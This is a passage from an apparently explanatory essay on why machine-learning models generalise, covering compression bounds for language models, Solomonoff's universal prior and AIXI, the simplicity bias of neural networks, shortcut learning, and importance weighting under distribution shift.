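A soft bias can also replace a symmetry that engineers would otherwise build in. Wilson describes earlier work on molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. A model with a soft preference for that symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in. Where the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the soft version did much better than the built-in one.

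This is a good answer to the claim that large networks ought to overfit, but it does not explain why training finds compressible networks, because the bound takes the compressed size as given. Experiments suggest that neural networks favour compressible functions, but Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compression.

### Bounds for language models

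Language models are a harder case. They predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats with natural logarithms or bits with base-2 logarithms. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the simplest bounds have to count whole documents as examples, and language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a non-vacuous bound of this kind required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

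Their own bound counts tokens. In their typical case, the model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, compression leaves 3 bits per parameter, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The bound then allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of just under 4, well below the roughly 11 nats of random guessing. About 1.2 of the 1.8 nats come from the size of the compressed model, and most of the rest comes from a technical step that stops the loss from becoming infinite when the model gives a token almost no probability.

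Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because it did not compress properly. The bound was tighter for larger models. Rounding the parameters harmed these models less, and their losses varied less from token to token. The guarantee covers only new draws of the next token in contexts from the training text, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to whole new texts still needs study.

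*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of parameters in a generalisation bound with the number of features that a model actively uses, which is on the order of ten thousand. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 bits of random guessing. With 32,000 samples, it was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. Gemma-2B, a larger model, had a bound of 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. The two non-vacuous bounds are still far from tight, since the measured losses were 7.37 bits for GPT-2 Small and 6.43 bits for Gemma-2B.

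The choice of prior can decide whether a bound is useful. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies prompts that an algorithm selected for working well on a few examples. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and there are 1,000 examples. If all such prompts have equal weight, the countable-hypothesis bound gives a margin of 33 points. If the prior instead comes from a language model that gives each token of this prompt a probability of one in eight, the bound is still correct and the margin falls to 15 points.

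The strongest results so far concern fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model for a task. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, by rewarding answers that a program could check. Their prior starts from the original model, so the bound depends only on how long a description the change needs. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its size. They then trained a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

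In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and only 6 to 11 points below what the student actually scored. The student therefore cannot have merely memorised its training questions. However, the guarantee requires that the prior not depend on the training sample, which is hard to check because the original model may have seen some of the same public questions when it was first trained.

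### A prior as a belief about the environment

In all these bounds, the prior plays no part in the model's answers. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, uses its prior to make predictions. Suppose that it sees a sequence of zeros and ones and must give a probability for the next digit. Each candidate environment $\mu_i$ assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite sequence $x$. The learner gives the candidates prior weights $w_i$ and predicts with the mixture

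$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

After seeing $x$, its probability that the next digit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover every pattern that a computer could produce. He started from a *universal Turing machine* $U$, an idealised general-purpose computer that can run any program. Feed it random coin tosses as its program. The *universal prior* of a sequence $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

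$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that extend a shorter one that already works. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a relatively high probability because a very short program can produce it. The results of a million fair coin tosses usually have no program much shorter than the list itself. A nearly equivalent definition gives each environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity.

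The universal prior's main strength is *dominance*. The mixture contains $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ as one of its terms, so $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every sequence. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss in bits. As *Solomonoff induction* explains, this loss can therefore never exceed any candidate's by more than a constant. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, that low weight adds at most 100 bits to the mixture's total loss, however long the sequence is. The logarithm of $1/w$ also widened the margin in the countable-hypothesis bound.

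### The choice of machine, and Occam's razor

The universal prior depends on the machine $U$, much as Goodman's "shortest description" depends on the vocabulary. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$, such that for every $x$

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The constant is at most the length of an interpreter that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$, and this length does not depend on $x$. Wilson expects it to be a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) stresses that it can be arbitrarily large and that there is no principled way to choose the most natural machine. Wilson is right about large datasets, but Sterkenburg's concern matters for small ones. An extra kilobyte would raise the margin in the million-example calculation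 from 5.9 points to 7.9. For someone who has tasted ten papayas, the same 8,000 bits could outweigh the evidence from all ten.

There is an argument that the universal prior can justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Its premises are that Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible sequences, and that their predictions converge on the true probabilities in every *effective* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

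Sterkenburg's reply rests on a 2013 theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. It shows that Solomonoff's predictors, one for each choice of machine, are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that have effective weights and give positive weight to all effective environments and to nothing else. "Favours simplicity" therefore means no more than "assumes that the environment is effective". Any Bayesian mixture converges on the truth if the truth is among its candidates, so the argument shows only that a predictor that assumes an effective environment will succeed in one. This seems decisive against the argument as a proof of Occam's razor, because some machine makes "grue" simpler than "green", and its predictor has the same guarantee. In *Universal prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) goes further and questions compressibility as a measure of simplicity.

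No computer can run the universal predictor exactly, either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it. In lectures on the *Epistemology and theory of machine learning* (2023), Sterkenburg concludes that allowing predictors that a computer can only approximate does not avoid the problem. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that universal priors for different machines converge as data accumulate, but computable approximations to them do not always converge.

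### When the learner also acts

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. His agent, *AIXI*, has a universal prior over environments that respond to actions with observations and rewards. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards under that prior, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI is not computable, but theorists have used it as an ideal of what an agent could do with no knowledge of its environment.

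Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this ideal depends heavily on the machine. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays zero reward forever after a single departure from it. For a small number $\varepsilon$, combine the two as

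$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is also a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it. Leike and Hutter call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and rewards are rescaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. After the first observation, the agent assigns about 99% probability to $\nu$ and 1% to $\xi$. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is below 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from following $\pi$, it will follow $\pi$. While it does, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves its beliefs unchanged.

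The same distortion would have little effect on a predictor. Since $\xi'$ is at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, replacing $\xi$ with $\xi'$ adds at most $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$, or 7.6 bits, to the predictor's log loss over the whole future. A predictor observes the next digit whatever it predicted, so it keeps receiving evidence against any false belief about the sequence, whereas an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what another policy would have earned.

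An agent that cares about later rewards can fail even at a prediction task. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a policy $\pi$ that gets only every third digit right, it will score one third, which is worse than guessing. If it cares only about the next reward, it does well, because a threat about future rewards doesn't affect its choices.

AIXI therefore has no invariance theorem. A well-known measure of machine intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter also show that this measure can give almost any result, depending on the universal Turing machine that defines the prior. For some machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They construct a second bad prior, for agents with a finite lifetime, under which every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes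 another, under which a computable version of AIXI takes no action.

These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter suggest regarding the machines behind them as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to the more general fact that an agent discounting the future has to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

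Additional exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. With another method, BayesExp, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy falls to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. However, the agent sometimes takes actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration is safest where every mistake is reversible. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to any state, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally.

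### What the bounds assume about new data

The countable-hypothesis, VC and PAC-Bayes bounds described above limit the gap between error on the training sample and error on fresh data from $P$, but not the gap between error on $P$ and error on $Q$.

Goodman's emeralds show that the bounds give no information about cases that $P$ does not cover. A sample collected before 2030 contains only emeralds examined before 2030, so "green" and "grue" both have zero empirical risk and zero risk under $P$. The bounds hold for both hypotheses, which disagree only about emeralds first examined from 2030 onward.

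The universal mixture can adapt to such a change because a process that switches from green to blue in 2030 is computable and so already has some weight in the mixture. But it adapts by learning from the correct answers as they arrive, and a classifier that stops learning before deployment cannot do this.

Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only when deployment matches the training distribution. They also show that if the developer fixed the model without using labelled data from $Q$, it counts as a single hypothesis chosen in advance when tested on those data, so the bound has no penalty for its description length. With 10,000 labelled cases from deployment, the margin would be 1.2 points at 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size or the prior.

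## The preference for simple functions in neural networks

Training finds compressible networks partly because networks are already biased towards simple functions before training. Random weights produce a simple function far more often than a random choice among all possible functions would.

### The prior that random weights define

Most of a network's parameters are called *weights*. If $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the starting weights, the implicit prior of a function $f$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ drawn from it computes $f$:

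$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta\sim P_{\text{par}}}\big[\text{the network with weights }\theta\text{ computes }f\big]$$

For a small problem, we can estimate $P(f)$ by drawing weights many times and counting how often each function turns up.

Now suppose we kept drawing weights until the network fitted every example in the training sample $S$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending with a function $f$ that fits $S$ would be

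$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}$$

The data rule out some functions but leave the ratios among the rest unchanged.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied this prior on a problem with 128 possible inputs, each a list of seven yes-or-no values. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, ways to label these inputs. The network had ten layers of 40 units each, and they drew its weights 100 million times. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

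Earlier studies had found a bias towards simple functions but could rarely change its strength, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing how widely a network's starting weights were spread. The effect depends on the network's *activation function*, which each unit applies to its total input. The spread hardly affects the bias with *ReLU*, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, but a wider spread weakens the bias with tanh, an S-shaped function. The team compared tanh networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, which behave much like ReLU networks, with others where it was 8.

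They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any given 64 labels, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the scale-1 networks made far fewer errors on the unseen inputs than the scale-8 networks. The scale-1 networks usually found a simpler function than the target, and the scale-8 networks found a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

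Errors on new images also rose as the starting weights spread more widely in tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. These problems are too large for a full calculation of the prior, but random networks with more widely spread weights computed more complex functions, which is consistent with a weaker bias towards simple ones. When the researchers replaced a quarter or a half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of a stronger bias towards simple functions shrank.

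### Why the bias has to be so strong

The scale-8 networks failed even though the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. There are so many complex functions that this bias towards simple ones was not enough.

A description of $K$ bits can take $2^K$ forms, so the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Suppose each of them has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Together, they have a probability proportional to

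$$2^K\times 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured at scale 1. If $\alpha$ is less than 1, the total probability grows exponentially with complexity, so random weights mostly produce complex functions.

A rough calculation gives the cost in data. Let $|X|$ be the number of possible inputs and $K^*$ the complexity of the correct function, whose prior weight is then $2^{-\alpha K^*}$. Most functions have a complexity close to $|X|$. There are about $2^{|X|}$ of these, each with weight $2^{-\alpha |X|}$, and about one in $2^n$ fits $n$ training examples by luck. The correct function outweighs all the lucky ones once

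$$n \;>\; \alpha K^* + (1-\alpha)\,|X|$$

Suppose inputs have 20 yes-or-no features, so that $|X|$ is about a million, and the correct function takes 1,000 bits to describe. With $\alpha=1$, about 1,000 examples are enough. With $\alpha=0.99$, the learner needs about 11,500, and with $\alpha=0.9$ it needs more than 100,000. The calculation ignores functions that are almost right, but it shows why a small weakness in the bias can be so expensive when the training sample covers little of the input space. (On a problem with only 128 inputs, the bias has to weaken much more before it fails. For a 20-bit target, $\alpha=0.5$ would require 74 examples.)

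In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) stressed that a somewhat weaker bias towards simplicity might still count as an Occam's razor yet perform much worse. The statement that "networks prefer simple functions" is therefore too vague to explain their success.

Another of their experiments shows that the bias can replace a hard limit on the hypothesis class. They discarded any function above a chosen complexity, then gradually raised this limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further made a learner without a bias steadily worse but had little effect on the scale-1 network, which rarely found the complex functions even when they were allowed.

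### How much the training method matters

The standard method for training large networks is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Nobody trains a large network by drawing random weights until it fits, so $P(f)$ explains the result of training only if SGD finds functions about as often as random drawing would.

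For the seven-input problem, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found, which suggests that the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the architecture. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) also attributes this preference mostly to the architecture, citing earlier work in which networks generalised well when trained without random batches, or without gradients at all.

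The idea behind this view is the *volume hypothesis*. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well may simply take up far more room than those that do not, so that almost any search would find one. The direct test is "guess and check", which means drawing weights until they fit and then measuring the error on new data. The results have been mixed:

- With few training examples, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that making networks wider improved generalisation, and that this benefit came from SGD. Making them deeper harmed SGD and random drawing about equally, which points to the architecture.
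- Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.
- Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that earlier experiments with conflicting results had used training sets of different sizes. In their own tests on binary networks, the advantage of gradient training over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew.

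The last result may partly reconcile the others, since an effect of SGD that matters with few examples could fade with many. It does not resolve the first two studies' conflicting results on depth.

Gradient methods also differ in their preference for simple functions. Muon is a recent method that developers have adopted for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of it on networks without activation functions. In these networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, so the learned function becomes complex only gradually. Muon rescales each update so that the network learns all the patterns at the same speed. This makes training faster, but the network no longer passes through the simpler solutions.

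The choice of training method can affect generalisation even when both SGD and simplified Muon fit the training data perfectly. In one experiment, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and a shared middle layer connected them to seven outputs. The correct answer for each number was the same throughout. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and output. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35 pairs, whereas the one trained with simplified Muon memorised the 14 and failed on the rest. The architecture and data were identical, so $P(f)$ cannot account for the difference. $P(f)$ is a good first approximation to a network's implicit prior under ordinary gradient descent, but other training methods can change that prior considerably.

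### Whether real problems have simple answers

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the correct functions are simple too. Goldblum and colleagues collected evidence that they often are, and that the bias applies to more than one kind of data.

They first used trained classifiers to compress the labels of real datasets. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability $p$, a code based on its predictions needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label. Anyone decoding the labels also needs the classifier, so its compressed size counts towards the total. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 pictures in ten categories. Listing the labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. If the classifier's predictions reduce this to an average of half a bit per label, or 25,000 bits, and the classifier itself takes 40,000 bits, the total is 65,000. Fewer than one in $2^{100{,}000}$ random lists of labels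 could be shortened by that much.

Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and most of the tabular datasets they tried. This is strong evidence against the idea that real labels come from Wolpert's uniform distribution. They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset.

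In their second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained *convolutional networks* on tables of data about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements. These networks were designed for images and rely on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Each column of a table became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds on their error came close to the measured rates. Since the assumption about neighbours was useless for this data, the researchers attribute almost all of the networks' success to the bias towards simple functions.

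The third set of experiments tested language models. One test used number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas; for example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, most clearly in the largest version of the model. GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from human text, but GPT-2 models with random weights also generated repetitive sequences such as 0000000000 exponentially more often than irregular ones of the same length. Models trained on text showed an even stronger preference, so training adds to a bias that is already partly present before it begins.

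### What a good match with past data can justify

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. Their results show that the uniform average is irrelevant to the datasets they examined. But expecting the next dataset to suit the networks too is the kind of inference Hume questioned.

Selection may also partly explain the match. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, suggest that researchers arrived at today's activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, networks suit familiar data partly because researchers dropped the designs that did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises the possibility that people also create some of the data's simplicity when they collect, sort and standardise it. A system in deployment may receive data that nobody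 has prepared in this way.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also objects to calling the bias a form of Occam's razor. The classical generalisation guarantee for small classes holds even if every function in the class is very complicated. Conversely, the class of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite VC dimension. The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, as with "green" and "grue", and the paper finds no comparable theorem that connects such simplicity to generalisation. Compression bounds come closest, but whether they are tight depends on the problem.

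One explanation for the success of machine learning is that the world itself is simple. That success might be evidence that the world is simple, but the claim then adds little as an explanation. Narrower claims are easier to test. For example, the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images share particular statistical regularities, and that deep networks are good at finding them. This would explain success on images without implying anything about other kinds of data, such as medical records.

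When Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the bias towards simple functions, generalisation changed with it. This shows that the bias was responsible for good predictions on simple targets, and the objection does not undermine that explanation. But the objection seems right that the bias alone does not justify expecting good predictions in deployment, since the experiment cannot show that the targets there will be simple.

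### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Even when the correct rule is fairly simple, a wrong one may be simpler. In a well-known test, a classifier has to separate waterbirds from land birds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water, and most of the land birds in front of land. A network can therefore classify most of these pictures just by detecting water, which is simpler than recognising beaks, feet and feathers in many poses.

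Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. A rule that uses only the background is then right 95% of the time, both in training and on new pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem. If the system learns this rule and is then used on pictures of ducks in fields, it will classify them as land birds. A stronger preference for simple functions would make this failure more likely.

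*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a preference against simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took evolution millions of years and has occupied engineers for decades, so a trivial solution to a vision problem probably relies on a superficial feature. One application is to train a very small network on the dataset first. If that network does well on a task that should be hard, the dataset may contain a shortcut.

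### How the amount of data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will rely on a shortcut. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that would let someone who already has the inputs recover all the training labels. The message must describe the learned rule and then correct its mistakes. On average over training sets of $N$ examples, the learner picks the rule $p$ that minimises

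$$\underbrace{L(p)}_{\text{model cost}}\;+\;N\times\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)\big]}_{\text{excess data cost}}$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The second term is $N$, the number of examples, times the extra bits per label that result from using the rule's probabilities $p_x$ instead of the true ones, $p^*_x$. Only the second term grows with $N$, so a longer but more accurate rule gives a smaller total when there are enough examples.

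Suppose the bird photographs come from several nature reserves, and that each reserve's camera leaves a faint mark on its pictures. Three rules compete. The shortcut uses only the background. The robust rule uses only the bird. The third rule identifies the reserve from the camera mark and adds what it has learned about birds and backgrounds there, which helps when the bird is blurred. This third rule predicts best on the training reserves but may fail at a new one. With invented costs in bits, the totals are:

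| Rule | Model cost | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 6,100 | 300,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 51,000 |
| Environment-reading | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The shortcut has the lowest total for 1,000 examples, the robust rule for 20,000, and the environment-reading rule for a million. The shortcut and the robust rule have equal totals when $100+0.30N=1{,}000+0.05N$, which gives $N=3{,}600$. The robust rule and the environment-reading rule have equal totals when $1{,}000+0.05N=10{,}000$, which gives $N=180{,}000$, so the learner uses the robust rule only between these two sizes.

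The lower limit fits the common advice to collect more data, and more varied data helps too. If pictures from additional reserves made the background less reliable and raised the shortcut's excess code length to 0.50 bits, the learner would choose the robust rule from 2,000 examples onwards. The upper limit is less intuitive, because more data from the same environments can make a system less robust. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes protect against fragile rules. There may also be no window at all. If describing the robust rule took 9,000 bits, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-reading rule at 33,000 examples.

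The account was tested on images of handwritten digits, where a small network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The images came from two artificial environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first test, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit always predicted it. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

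The second test used equal numbers of examples from both environments, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. They then replaced one column of pixels with a watermark, chosen from 50 patterns specific to that environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use colour to predict the label without error. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and fell as the networks learned the watermarks.

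Marty and colleagues repeated the tests with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, using both features near a switch point, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

The correlation is impressive, but the way Marty and colleagues measured model cost limits what it shows. They trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss before the learning curve levelled off. A rule is "simple" in this sense if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that we can predict which feature a network will use when several are available from how quickly it learns each one separately. To make that prediction, a developer must already know the features and be able to isolate them. Real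 features also overlap, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover this.

### When a weaker bias works better

Teney and colleagues looked for tasks on which the usual bias towards simple functions is too strong. They used an algorithm to design the activation function for each task. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity by how much a network's output varied along straight lines between training inputs.

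For image classification, the algorithm produced smooth activation functions very close to those already in use, and accuracy hardly changed. When the same networks had to predict the category as a number, new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the better networks computed more complex functions. Standard networks also did worse than decision trees on many of 16 real tabular datasets, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The new activation functions closed that gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

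This is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' success with tables. They showed that a general bias towards simplicity is enough for good predictions, and Teney and colleagues showed that a bias suited to the particular table can do better.

Teney and colleagues also tested for shortcuts with images that each combined a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. Standard networks relied on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than guessing (10%) when only the photograph predicted the label. A different activation function shifted them towards the photograph, but with enough further training they again relied mainly on the digit. The algorithm that found this function needed held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature the networks should use.

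A stronger simplicity bias can improve performance under distribution shift. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of large models that match images with text. They measured it by comparing how strongly a model responded to gradual changes across an image and to fine detail. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution images but were worse at resisting direct *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

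Which training method generalises better can also depend on which pattern in the training data is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD's best accuracy was higher than Muon's, because the digit was the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

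## When a learned rule transfers to a different distribution

Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph but is yellow in deployment. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use this example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to show that different rules can fit the same training data. The rule "cat" fits, but so does "cat XOR yellow pixel", where XOR (exclusive or) means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. The rules agree whenever the pixel is red, but when it is yellow, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

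Nobody expects a real network to fail this way. But as with "green" and "grue", both rules have zero risk under $P$, so bounds on that risk cannot distinguish between them, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other.

### Reweighting the training data

*Importance weighting* corrects for covariate shift, where only the inputs change, by counting each training example in proportion to how much more common its input is in deployment, $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$. The weighted error in training then equals the risk in deployment:

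$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\big]=R_Q(h)$$

The philosopher David Corfield gives an earlier pixel example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). The top-left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the deployment images. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the dark-pixel images wrong and 10% of the others. Its risk is 2.8% in training and 8.2% in deployment. Weighting the dark-pixel training images by 20/80 = 0.25 and the others by 80/20 = 4 gives a training error of $0.8\times0.25\times1\%+0.2\times4\times10\% = 8.2\%$, which equals the deployment risk.

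Reweighting only works if the training data contain both kinds of image. In the cat example, $P(x)$ is zero for every photograph with a yellow pixel, so there are no such examples to weight. Having very few is nearly as bad. If one training photograph in 1,000 had a yellow pixel and half of those in deployment did, each training photograph with a yellow pixel would get a weight of 500, and ten photographs out of 10,000 would carry half the total weight. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls the resulting high variance the method's main drawback, because a few bad examples with large weights can ruin the estimate.

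Weighting may also be unnecessary. In the opening chapter of the same 2009 book, Amos Storkey argues that it helps only if the correct rule is not among the models the learner can choose from. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and weighting moves its errors to inputs that are rare in deployment. A model flexible enough to follow the whole curve doesn't have this problem. For kernel methods, a family of flexible models, *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that unweighted learning is already close to optimal if the weights have an upper limit. If the weights have no upper limit but their average square is finite, unweighted learning still converges on the right answer, but more slowly than weighted learning.

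Deep networks are so flexible that importance weights can stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affected networks early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the classes in the training data. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but developers had no principled way to choose how much. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on CIFAR-10. It also reports that weighting made little difference in three tests with covariate shift, though the dataset may have been a poor choice for those tests.

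### How much overlap is enough

Aaronson and colleagues measure overlap with the *weight ratio*, which they take from 2012 work by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner. For a target error $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E\,:\,Q(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}$$

Here $E$ can be any set of inputs that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment. The ratio is at most 1, and it is low if some such set was much rarer in training than in deployment.

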